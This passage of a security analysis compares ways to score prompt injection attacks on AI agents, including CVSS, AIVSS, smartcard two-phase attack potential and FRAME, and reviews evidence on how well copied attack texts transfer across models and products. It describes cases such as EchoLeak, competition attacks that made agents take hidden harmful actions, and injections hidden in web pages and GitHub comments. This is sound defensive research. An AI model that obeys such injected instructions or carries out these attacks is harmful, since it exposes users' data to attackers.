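Human raters found larger differences. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used DREAD to rate 50 attacks on language models in schools and universities. Their overall scores for the five types of prompt injection range from 5.5 to 9, with direct injection at 9 and indirect at 8. Exploitability, the rating closest to attack potential, ranges from 5 (specialised skills or tools) to 10 (no skill, or tools that anyone can get). The scale's steps of 2.5 make small differences look bigger, and Zahid and colleagues say that other experts would probably give different scores. They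 still put 36 of the 50 attacks in the top two categories and none in the lowest.

Their ransomware example shows how much the rating depends on which attacker the analyst has in mind. They rate ransomware at 7 for an attacker who builds it alone, and note that an attacker who rents a ready-made version needs much less skill. They say that raising reproducibility to 10 would bring the average to 9.5, but with their other ratings unchanged, the average would be 8. Copying an attack text is similar to renting ransomware. By the wording of their scale, all five types of prompt injection would get 10 for exploitability once someone had published a text that worked, so their exploitability scores would no longer differ.

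### Whether a routine question counts as user interaction

The CVSS method in ISO/SAE 21434 uses the exploitability part of CVSS 3.1, which multiplies a constant by four values:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

An attacker who emails an assistant works over a network (0.85) and needs no account on the target system (0.85). Complexity is low if the attack needs no special conditions (0.77). If nobody except the attacker has to do anything, user interaction is worth 0.85, and the result is the highest the formula can give:

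8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

However, many assistants read an email only when the owner asks about her messages. If her question counts as user interaction, the last value drops to 0.62 and the result is about 2.84. A data model from TH Nürnberg, a technical university, gives the standard's recommended bands: high from 2.96 to 3.89, medium from 2.00 to 2.95, low from 1.06 to 1.99, and very low from 0.12 to 1.05. Counting her question as user interaction therefore lowers the feasibility from high to medium.

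The attack vector and the privileges are the same for almost any injection by email or web page, which leaves four possible results:

| Attack complexity | User interaction | Exploitability | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 3.89 | High |
| Low | Required | 2.84 | Medium |
| High | None | 2.22 | Medium |
| High | Required | 1.62 | Low |

By this calculation, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan did not make, three of their eight prompt injections would rate high, one medium and four low. So at least one method the standard permits gives different injections different scores. But the differences depend on two either-or judgements, and reasonable people could make both of them differently.

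The formula also measures defences poorly. Suppose a developer makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends anything. An analyst who had not counted the owner's question as user interaction would now count the confirmation, and feasibility would fall from high to medium. For an analyst who had already counted the question, the same defence would leave the score unchanged, because CVSS 3.1 has only two levels for user interaction. Under the attack potential method, which has no factor for user interaction, both analysts would start at 0 points.

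Röttgermann and colleagues expect the standard's three methods to disagree. For the copied email, the attack-potential and attack-vector methods give a rating of high, and CVSS gives high or medium.

### How two organisations scored EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. According to PT Security's *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), an attacker could put instructions in an email that made Copilot send out sensitive data without the victim clicking on anything. The record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, has one score from Microsoft and another from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

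| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Damage beyond the flawed system | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Overall score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

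Both scorers give the maximum for effort and disagree only about impact. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also changed only its rating of technical impact. Its first rating was "partial", as Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows, and the current record has "total".

Microsoft and the NVD both chose "none" for user interaction, although Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces a social media post saying that the email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. That choice seems defensible, since people use an assistant to ask it routine questions. But if they had counted the question as user interaction, exploitability would have been 2.84, and the overall score would have dropped to 8.2 (high) for Microsoft and 6.5 (medium) for the NVD.

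The language models in Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study rated indirect prompt injection as high in complexity and requiring user interaction. Those ratings give a score of 1.62, or low feasibility, while Microsoft and the NVD put EchoLeak, the same general kind of attack, at the top of the scale. EchoLeak may have been easier than the attack the models scored, but a gap of two bands suggests that the choice of scorer can matter as much as the choice of attack.

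Microsoft's score also includes notes that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix existed. CVSS can use such notes to adjust the overall score, so the adjusted score would change if a working attack text began to circulate. The exploitability value in ISO/SAE 21434 does not include these notes.

### AIVSS, a scoring system for agents

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced a system designed for AI agents in March 2026. In AIVSS, OWASP start from a score in CVSS 4.0 and raise it according to what the agent can do:

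uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors gets 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools, its long-term memory, its links to other agents and its ability to modify itself. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goal until its answers become inaccurate. The CVSS score is 2.1, because the attack is complex and does little damage. The ten factors add up to 6.5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98. Adding this to the CVSS score gives a final score of 7.1, which is high.

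The CVSS score and the threat multiplier reflect the attacker's effort, but none of the ten factors measures it. The multiplier is 0.5 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 once somebody has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 1 once attackers are exploiting the flaw. OWASP make 0.97 the default because prompt injections are often plain language that needs no adapting, and because AI systems can turn a published description into a working attack. The default therefore builds the argument about copied attack texts into the formula. In the example above, the score would be 4.7 before publication, 7.1 after it and 7.2 once real attacks began, so nearly all of the increase comes from publication.

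But AIVSS makes the scores more alike. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. The formula does this by design, since it adds part of the gap between each CVSS score and 10, and low scores have the largest gaps.

Defences can lower the score through the mitigation factor, which is 1 if they are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and validated. With strong defences, all ten examples would fall to between 4.7 and 6.7, which is medium. An organisation could therefore show that its defences had helped, but the percentage reduction would be the same for every risk. OWASP call the 0.67 provisional and expect to adjust it as users report results. They also warn that AIVSS scores only rank risks, so a step from 5 to 6 need not equal a step from 9 to 10,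 although the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings that also show only order.

### Whether a uniform rating is a fault

A high rating for every copied attack text may be correct. If anyone can paste the text into an email, the attack is easy, and a scale that gave such attacks different ratings would show differences that don't exist. The rating is also useful for comparing prompt injection with other kinds of attack. The door-lock attack, at 21 points, has low feasibility, and a carmaker with a limited budget would want to know that an injection through the voice assistant is much easier.

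Prompt injection attacks can be ranked by impact, as the Gemini scenarios were. Their risks ranged from low to critical, although nearly all had the same likelihood. EchoLeak fits this pattern too, since its scorers disagreed only about impact.

If feasibility is always rated high, a developer can lower the risk only by limiting the damage, for example by requiring approval before an assistant can send email. This agrees with NIST's advice to assume that some injections will get through. OWASP likewise recommends restricting the agent when most of an AIVSS score comes from the uplift.

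The reply works well for deciding which threats to deal with first, but less well for judging defences that leave the damage unchanged. A developer choosing between two filters needs to know which one makes attacks harder, and impact is the same with either. Two agents with identical tools can also differ widely in how often attacks succeed. Recording the total alongside the band would help a little, because totals of 0 and 11 both count as high feasibility but describe very different attackers.

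## The view that finding an attack and repeating it need separate scores

An expert who spends a week writing an attack with specialised equipment scores 11, and a stranger who copies the text from her website the next day scores 0. A single score can describe only one of them. On this view, an analyst should therefore score identification, which means finding and developing an attack for the first time, separately from exploitation, which means repeating it on another target.

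Smartcard evaluators have for years scored finding an attack separately from repeating it. Nobody seems to have published scores for prompt injection under their method, but its tables are simple enough to apply.

### How the smartcard method works

The current rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's copy is still marked as a draft, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made the document applicable to smartcard certifications at the two highest grades, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

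ENISA's reason for the split is that people who use certificates to manage risk need to know how much effort it takes to demonstrate an attack, and how much it takes to repeat the attack once someone has published a script for it online.

Identification covers creating the attack and showing that it works on the product. It ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. ENISA then assumes that a different attacker follows the script on another copy of the product. The second attacker often needs less time and expertise than the first, because the script may specify exactly when and where on the chip to apply a disturbance. ENISA calls full sharing of the script the worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep a profitable attack to themselves.

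| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
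| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (known to only a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Access | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
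| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

Special test samples are copies of the product with protections switched off or with secrets the evaluator already knows. Evaluators can award the points for "over four months" only if their measurements justify extrapolating that far. If any factor is "not practical", the product gets the top rating against that attack.

The evaluator adds the two columns and looks up the sum:

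| Sum of both phases | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | None (no rating) |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

The door-lock attack shows what separate scores add. Finding it takes an expert (5) up to a month (3) with restricted documents (2) and specialised tools (3), so identification scores 13. If a proficient attacker (2) with the expert's script can repeat it in under a day (3) but still has to buy the tools (4), exploitation scores 9 and the total is 22. An attack text might take just as long to find, but the second attacker would need only an ordinary computer, which scores 2 points.

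The CEM, the Common Criteria manual, also describes one attacker passing an attack to another. It assumes that identifying a weakness produces a step-by-step script that works on another copy of the product. Neither this assumption nor the manual's exception for freely distributed tools appears in its table, which gives one number for the whole attack.

### When the attack is already public

ENISA has a rule for new types of attack, which may take months to develop and then work on many products. The time and expertise spent on development count towards the score only until a date set by the certification body, the organisation that issues certificates. *JIL Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, the SOG-IS document that ENISA adapted, calls an attack "mature" after that date. Publication alone doesn't lower the score, because someone must first decide that the attack is mature,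 and ENISA gives no test for that decision.

Under the rule, an evaluator who applies a general technique to a new product still scores the work of adapting it. But ENISA doesn't say how to score identification when a finished script for that product is online. The definitions of expertise give some help, since an attacker who can turn a newly published paper into a working attack counts as an expert, while one who can follow a detailed, available procedure is only proficient. The difference between a paper and a usable procedure can be large for hardware, but it may disappear for prompt injection, because a paper that prints the attack text contains the whole procedure.

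ENISA also tells evaluators not to lower a score because their laboratory has a procedure that outsiders lack. A laboratory with a private collection of attack texts should therefore score the effort an outsider would need to find those texts.

Evaluators were already arguing about public attacks in 2009. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009), presented at the International Common Criteria Conference, argued that certification lagged behind the real world. Laboratories had limited resources and varying expertise, while outside attackers included experts and collectively had unlimited resources. This gap mattered most for products that anyone could buy and study, and less for products in restricted settings, where a laboratory had better access than an attacker.

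Ruiz Gualda wanted scores to match the attacks in circulation, and questioned whether evaluators at the lower grades should be allowed to ignore any public knowledge. The CEM did not require evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 to know particular conference papers or university theses, and the 2022 edition keeps that exemption. The exemption makes some sense if only an expert can use a thesis, but much less for prompt injection, where a layman can copy a sentence out of one.

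The 2009 proposal would keep a single score and update it as public knowledge grows. The advantage of separate scores is that, before anyone publishes an attack, an evaluator can see how much effort repeating it will take.

### One attack text before and after publication

Suppose an expert spends three weeks finding an injection that gets past an assistant's defences. She uses public information and a search program she wrote, which counts as specialised equipment. Under the CEM, the attack scores 14, the same as the hypothetical three-week attack on Gemini's defences. In the smartcard table, identification scores 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. Anyone who has the text can repeat the attack in minutes with a laptop, so exploitation scores 2.

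Then she publishes the text.

| | CEM total | Identification | Exploitation | Two-phase sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 14 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Published, but not yet mature | 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Published and mature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last row extends ENISA's rule on mature attacks to a single attack text. It also assumes that nobody needs the search program any more, which leaves 1 point for the laptop.

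The CEM total before publication measures how hard it would be to find an attack from scratch, which a developer needs to know when choosing a defence. It is 14 points, so the attack feasibility is medium. The total after publication measures how hard the attack is to repeat now that its text is public. It is 0, so the feasibility is high, and a company that updates its TARA should use this figure.

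The certifier uses the two-phase sum to judge whether the complete attack, from the first idea to its use on a victim, takes more effort than the grade requires. In this example it doesn't, before or after publication, because both sums, 13 and 3, fall below the lowest band. The sums are also on a different scale from CEM totals, so a product whose easiest successful attack scores 14 meets AVA_VAN.3 under the CEM but would get no rating under the smartcard rules.

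The exploitation score alone measures how much work each further attacker has to do. It was 2 from the day the expert finished, so a developer could have seen then that anyone could use the attack if it leaked. The developer couldn't have seen this from the CEM total. However, ENISA has no bands for exploitation alone, so an analyst can compare the 2 with the door lock's 9 but can't turn either into a rating.

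### Whether the sum hides the cost of copying

Two attacks can have the same sum and very different consequences. Suppose an expert (5) with a laptop (1) takes two months (5) to find an injection, and can find it only because she has design details known to a few people at the developer (9). Identification scores 20 and exploitation scores 2, so the sum is 22, the same as for the door lock. A certificate based on the sum would rate the two products as equally resistant, although the injection is much easier to repeat than the attack on the lock.

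ENISA gives a similar example of a shared secret, in which every card of one type contains the same master key. Once an attacker has extracted the key, the script already includes it, so exploitation generally adds no points. The points for finding the key still count towards the total.

The smartcard tables limit the problem. They give exploitation more points than identification for the same level of time, access or equipment, so an attack that is easy to repeat gets a much lower total. Suppose several experts in different fields need seven months to find an attack text with public information and ordinary computers. The CEM gives this attack 27 points, which is Beyond High. The smartcard tables give it only 16 (6 for time, 7 for expertise and 3 for the computers in the two phases), the lowest score that earns a Basic rating.

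The same compression makes the sum a poor measure of defences. If an expert working alone needs a week to find an attack text for one product and seven months for another, the sums are 10 and 14. Neither product gets a rating, although the second took about 30 times as long to break. An organisation comparing two filters would learn more from the identification times.

A defender of the sum could reply that a certificate concerns attacks nobody has discovered yet. If evaluators know a working attack, the developer should fix the flaw, and evaluators then need to judge only how hard the next attack will be to find. ENISA's treatment of software partly supports this, since evaluators don't score a software error they discover, and the developer has to correct it before the product can pass.

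But the reply assumes that the flaw can be fixed. A programmer can repair a buffer overflow, but blocking the text of one attack may not stop a reworded version. If evaluators applied the rule strictly to an agent, a single successful injection could fail the product until the developer found a defence against the whole family of attacks. Accepting a block on the exact wording instead would provide very little protection.

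Products with European certificates are also supposed to keep resisting known attacks. The European Commission's (2025) main regulation for the scheme lets a certificate holder request a new vulnerability assessment to confirm resistance "against present cyberattacks". It also provides for re-assessing an unchanged product when the threats to it change. Under the December 2025 amendment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails, though it can issue a new one with a different scope.

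The reply therefore justifies counting identification on the day of certification, but not leaving the exploitation score out of the certificate. Printing both scores next to their sum would take almost no extra work, since the evaluator has already calculated them.

### Objections from GlobalPlatform

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and software, already uses the two-phase method outside smartcards. It uses it to certify trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a phone's processor. In a conference talk on these products, Lavatelli describes a first attacker who finds a flaw, writes malicious software and distributes it, and a second who only runs it. According to Chavers, a certified product must resist every attack whose combined score for the two phases is below 21.

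O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, thinks the method fits connected devices badly. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* says evaluators apply it where it was never intended because few accepted alternatives exist. Smartcards run fairly simple software, face mostly physical attacks and are often hard to update. Connected devices get regular patches, and their makers worry more about remote attacks, to which the number of samples an attacker destroys has little relevance.

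O'Donoghue's main concern is scale. Many smartcards protect keys that a whole class of devices shares, so losing one key is a disaster. Newer devices each have their own key, so an attacker who extracts one has broken only one device, and the disaster comes if she finds an easy way to break all the others. This concern applies fairly strongly to prompt injection, where a text written for one victim may work unchanged on everyone who uses the same assistant, and possibly on users of other assistants. The exploitation score reflects that each repetition takes little effort, but not how many targets are available.

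The method also handles chains of flaws poorly. O'Donoghue describes an attack on Qualcomm's trusted execution environment that needed four vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 points for identification. (The inputs on the slide, an expert with standard equipment and up to a week or a month, give 8 or 9 in ENISA's table.) ENISA's rule is to score the complete path once, so expertise and equipment count once and only the time grows. Finding all four flaws and making them work together therefore scores about 9 to 11, barely more than finding one.

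For software, O'Donoghue would split expertise into general skill in analysing software and experience with the type of product. Tools would need their own scale, because hardware prices are a poor measure of them. The slides leave open whether the rating should include conditions such as local access or the victim having to open a file. Analysts face the same question with an assistant that reads a malicious email only when its owner asks about her messages.

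O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic under the time factor but doesn't propose a score for it. If software agents can search for attacks unattended, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the attacker's time or the agents', and the three weeks in the example might shrink to an afternoon. The identification score would then fall towards the exploitation score, and there would be less reason to keep the two scores separate.

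The slides also sketch three levels of resistance. At the lowest, a product withstands an attacker with limited time, little expertise on the target and public tools. At the middle level, the attacker has significant expertise and adapts her own tools, and at the highest she also has plenty of time for deeper analysis. Equivalent levels for agents might be resistance to published attack texts, to adapted ones, and to attacks developed for a particular product. A developer could test each level directly, which is harder with a sum of points.

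### Replacing or adding factors

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, replace the standard factors altogether. Their method covers attacks on machine-learning systems in general. Someone who knows the system answers a questionnaire with a particular attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. The answers give scores from 0 to 1 for conditions the attack needs, for example how easily the attacker can change the model's inputs or how much of its output she can see. FRAME then calculates:

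feasibility = product of the scores for all the conditions the attack needs

likelihood = rescaled feasibility × success rate in published studies

risk = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

Multiplying the scores, instead of averaging them as the Gemini study does, prevents an easy condition from offsetting a hard one. If three conditions score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.47 but the product is 0.04.

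The rescaling causes a different problem. FRAME takes the logarithm of each feasibility score and rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. If a defence made every attack ten times less feasible, the rescaled scores would hardly change. The method can therefore rank attacks on one system, but it can't show that the system has become safer. The printed formula for impact also seems wrong, since it gives a lower number for more severe damage, while Shapira and colleagues say the number should rise.

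FRAME was tested on six working systems, including a malware filter for email and a model that ranks product reviews, but none was an AI agent. Three experts rated its accuracy 9 out of 10 on average, and the systems' owners agreed with its rankings. But both groups were shown FRAME's answers instead of first ranking the attacks themselves, which makes agreement more likely. The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may catch an attacker who sends thousands.

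FRAME has no separate score for repeating an attack. An analyst could approximate one by completing the questionnaire twice, once for the expert who develops the attack and once for a stranger who copies it. That would help only if the questions covered what the copier lacks. But most of the conditions Shapira and colleagues describe concern access to the model and its data, which may be the same for both.

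The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, adapted the two-phase method to phone software in *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021). The document keeps the five factors and counts leaked or public exploits as standard equipment, worth 0 points in both phases. It adds a sixth factor, replicability, which applies only to exploitation and measures how well an attack carries over to other devices and versions of the software. An attack that works unchanged across a wide range gets 0 points, one that depends on flaws found mainly in older phones gets 3, and one that needs extensive changes for each version gets 6.

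The FIDO Alliance introduced the factor because phones vary more than smartcards, which are often identical when manufactured. Agents also vary in their models, standing instructions and tools. In the FIDO table, the expert's three-week injection scores 9 for identification (3 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment). If the text works on every agent, exploitation adds nothing, and 9 is too low for a rating. If it works on only one version of one assistant, exploitation adds 6, and the total of 15 gets a Basic rating. An evaluator can tell which score applies by trying the text on other agents.

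## Whether a copied attack text works on other agents

Copying an attack text takes almost no effort, but the attacker scores 0 only if the copy works on her target. If it fails, she has to rewrite it or have software do so, and that effort belongs in the score. She might aim the text at the same agent doing the same task, another product built on the same model, an agent with a different model, or the original product after an update. The evidence differs a good deal between these cases.

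Much of the evidence comes from public competitions that Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, using both direct and indirect attacks (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). A later competition covered only indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and keep any hint of it out of the agent's reply to the user.

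Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 of the successful texts, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They reran these texts on all 13 models and on two others. (Four models that can't process images got only 2,449 of them.)

### The same agent and task

Many texts failed when the researchers reran them in the same scenario on the model they had been written for. For the Claude and GPT models, and for some of the weaker models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least half of the texts worked again. A model can give different answers to the same input, so an exact copy can fail by chance. A text also needed only one success to enter the set, so some had probably succeeded by luck.

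A failed first attempt is a small obstacle for an attacker who copies a text, because she can send it again if nobody noticed. Her effort still scores close to 0.

### Another product built on the same model

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that takes an attack text from one commercial product and tries it on another that uses the same model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the closest test, which used a single template, with a gap for the harmful request, across simulated deployments with different instructions and tools. The template worked in 58 per cent of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33 per cent on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. The test seems to have used direct requests, and all five models are now old. Still, replacing a few words was often enough to make the attack work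 in a different deployment.

In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attack texts, all written by one participant. Together, these texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers looked for such groups only among successful attacks, so the failure rate can't be calculated from this finding.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers used software to write attack texts meant to work on many tasks at once, running it on simulated agents for office work, banking and workplace chat. They then tried the texts on a travel-booking agent that had not been used in writing them. The success rate averaged about 21 per cent across two models, GPT-5 and the smaller and weaker Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 never followed the texts, so Qwen3-4B must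 have followed them about 42 per cent of the time, close to its 45 per cent across all the tasks. Whether such a text works on a new agent can therefore depend on the model the agent runs on.

Products with the same model can also differ in what they let the model read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 injections from live web pages and gave 13 models the pages to summarise, in four formats. The models followed 3.9 per cent of the injections when they received the page as plain text, 1.1 per cent as HTML code, and 0.2 per cent as the full response from the web server. The code shows that the website had hidden the instruction from human visitors, and plain text removes that clue. Part of the difference also comes from errors, which occurred in about a quarter of the runs with the full server response because the input was too long for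 some of the models.

Removing hidden text can stop an attack. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected 43 attacks from GitHub and replayed them on five models with simulated tools. The attackers had put their instructions in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. One of the five models, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight of the attacks with the comments in place and none after the researchers removed them.

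An attack text published against one assistant may not work on another, even if both use the same model. Testing it takes minutes, and until someone has done so, the cautious choice is to score the copied text as if it works.

### A different model

The results for different models depend heavily on which model the text was written for. Dziemian and colleagues report these success rates for three of the sources:

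| Model the texts were written for | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to attack | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest to attack | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Across the full set, attack texts succeeded most often against Qwen3 VL (53 per cent) and least often against Opus 4.5 (2.5 per cent, or about 67 successes). The Opus figure overstates how well copying works on that model, because the set included 44 texts written for it. If at least half of those 44 worked again, at most 45 of the other 2,635 texts succeeded, or 1.7 per cent.

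Dziemian and colleagues suggest that texts which get past strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that weaker models share this weakness. That may be right, but 44 texts is a small sample, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the competition's results. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make the texts look more transferable than texts written for a single target. But the same pattern appeared in the 2025 competition, where models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

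Hofer and colleagues found much less transfer between developers. They generated their attack texts with GCG, a method that uses a model's internal calculations to choose gibberish-looking strings of characters to place around the attacker's request. They optimised the strings on Qwen3-4B, chose 20 combinations of user task and attacker's goal where the strings had worked at least once, and tried those strings on seven other models.

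| Target | Texts written for one task | Texts written for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The two studies' results can be reconciled because they tested different kinds of text. Gibberish tuned to one model's internals is unlikely to affect another company's model, while the competition's texts were mostly written by people in language that any model can read. Both studies also found that texts developed on a weak model rarely work on a strong one, so an attacker can't rely on developing a text on a free model and then using it against a well-defended agent.

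A product's rating can therefore depend on attacks that nobody aimed at it. Suppose an expert spends a month finding a text that works on the most resistant model available, and publishes it. The text will probably work on many weaker agents too, so their attack feasibility becomes high even though no one studied them. Publishing an attack on a weak agent has no such effect on the strong one. On the FIDO Alliance's replicability scale, the expert's text would get close to 0 points, while a string of gibberish that works on one family of models would get 3 or 6.

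### The same product after an update

Dziemian and colleagues reran their attack texts on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. It followed 16 per cent of them, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed 45 per cent.

The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because the set included texts written for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none written for the newer model. At most 369 texts (nine for each of 41 scenarios) were written for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked, it would have followed about 36 per cent of the rest, so most of the improvement is real. But the newer model still followed 16 per cent of the 2,679 texts, or more than 400, although nobody had adapted them to it.

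This result came from changing the model in a simulated agent. A company that updates a real product may change the model, the standing instructions, the filters and the tools at the same time. Google's own rerun of the calendar-invitation attacks comes closest to testing such an update, but Google published no success rates. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection isn't a problem developers solve once and leave behind.

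An update can also make an agent more vulnerable to old attack texts. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, GPT-5.6 Luna carried out 19 per cent of the GitHub attacks and the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none. If a developer moved an agent from Terra to Luna to save money, some texts that had never worked on it might start to work.

Later competitions may provide better evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026, as well as a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

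### Attack texts on live websites and in code repositories

Khodayari and colleagues found the same injection templates reused across the web, as would be expected if copying is easy. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, supplemented by two search services for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections and sorted them by wording into 363 templates. Of these, 54 templates covered 95 per cent of the injections, and the most common one appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

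These figures exaggerate how many people copy. One site owner can put the same sentence on every page, and the second most widespread template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The researchers also searched for 3,963 known phrases, a method that misses original wording. But another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, which would be hard to explain without some copying or a shared tool.

Most of the texts had little to do with theft. Many tried to make a visiting AI system produce nonsense, and thousands were meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system prompt. In the summarising test, small models followed 8 per cent of the plain-text injections, but the test involved no tools, so the result is weak evidence about harm from an agent.

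Google reached a similar conclusion from its scan of public web pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction. It did not find significant numbers of the more advanced data-theft texts that security researchers published in 2025, although anyone could have copied them. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google attributes the low level to attackers weighing costs against benefits, and to AI systems often failing to carry out a harmful action reliably even after an injection worked.

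The attacks on GitHub were rarer and more careful. Nakibly and Babo examined about 143 million items, such as bug reports and proposed code changes, and found 43 hidden attacks, or one in 3.3 million. Nineteen were attempts to steal passwords or other secrets from the agent, and 19 targeted projects run by large technology companies. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned only by reading the project's configuration files. In the clearest case of reuse, one account posted the same text in 11 places.

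It is unknown whether any of this did damage. Nakibly and Babo didn't measure harm on live systems, and four of the five models in their replay carried out none of the attacks. Each model could respond only once per attack, so the replay could have missed attacks that take several steps. They also mention GitInject, a project in which researchers reproduced 11 attacks on live GitHub workflows with agents from four AI providers. Those attacks worked, but the researchers launched them, so they don't show that real attackers did damage.

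In November 2026, 34 of the 43 texts were still online, including some in bug reports that the maintainers had closed. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from a year earlier for most of their Common Crawl pages, and 66 per cent of those copies already contained an injection. An attacker can leave a posted text in place until an agent follows it.

There is little evidence from private channels. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1 per cent of real résumés. No comparable count seems to exist for email, the channel used in many of the best-known demonstrations.

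Copied attacks may be rare because few people see a profit in them, so their rarity doesn't show that copying is hard. It is still a reason not to treat a high feasibility rating as a forecast that attacks will happen.

### What counts as knowledge of the target

Even when a copied attack text works on another agent, the attacker may need to fill in details such as a name or a tool. To test how much such details matter, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked an agent running on GPT-4o, changing only how the text addressed the model and the user. They used *AgentDojo*, their set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with 629 attack cases, on which Hofer and colleagues later built their experiments.

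| How the text addressed the model and the user | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Named neither | 45.8% |
| Named the user correctly | 46.1% |
| Named the model correctly | 44.8% |
| Named both correctly | 47.7% |
| Named the wrong user | 23.2% |
| Named the wrong model | 23.7% |

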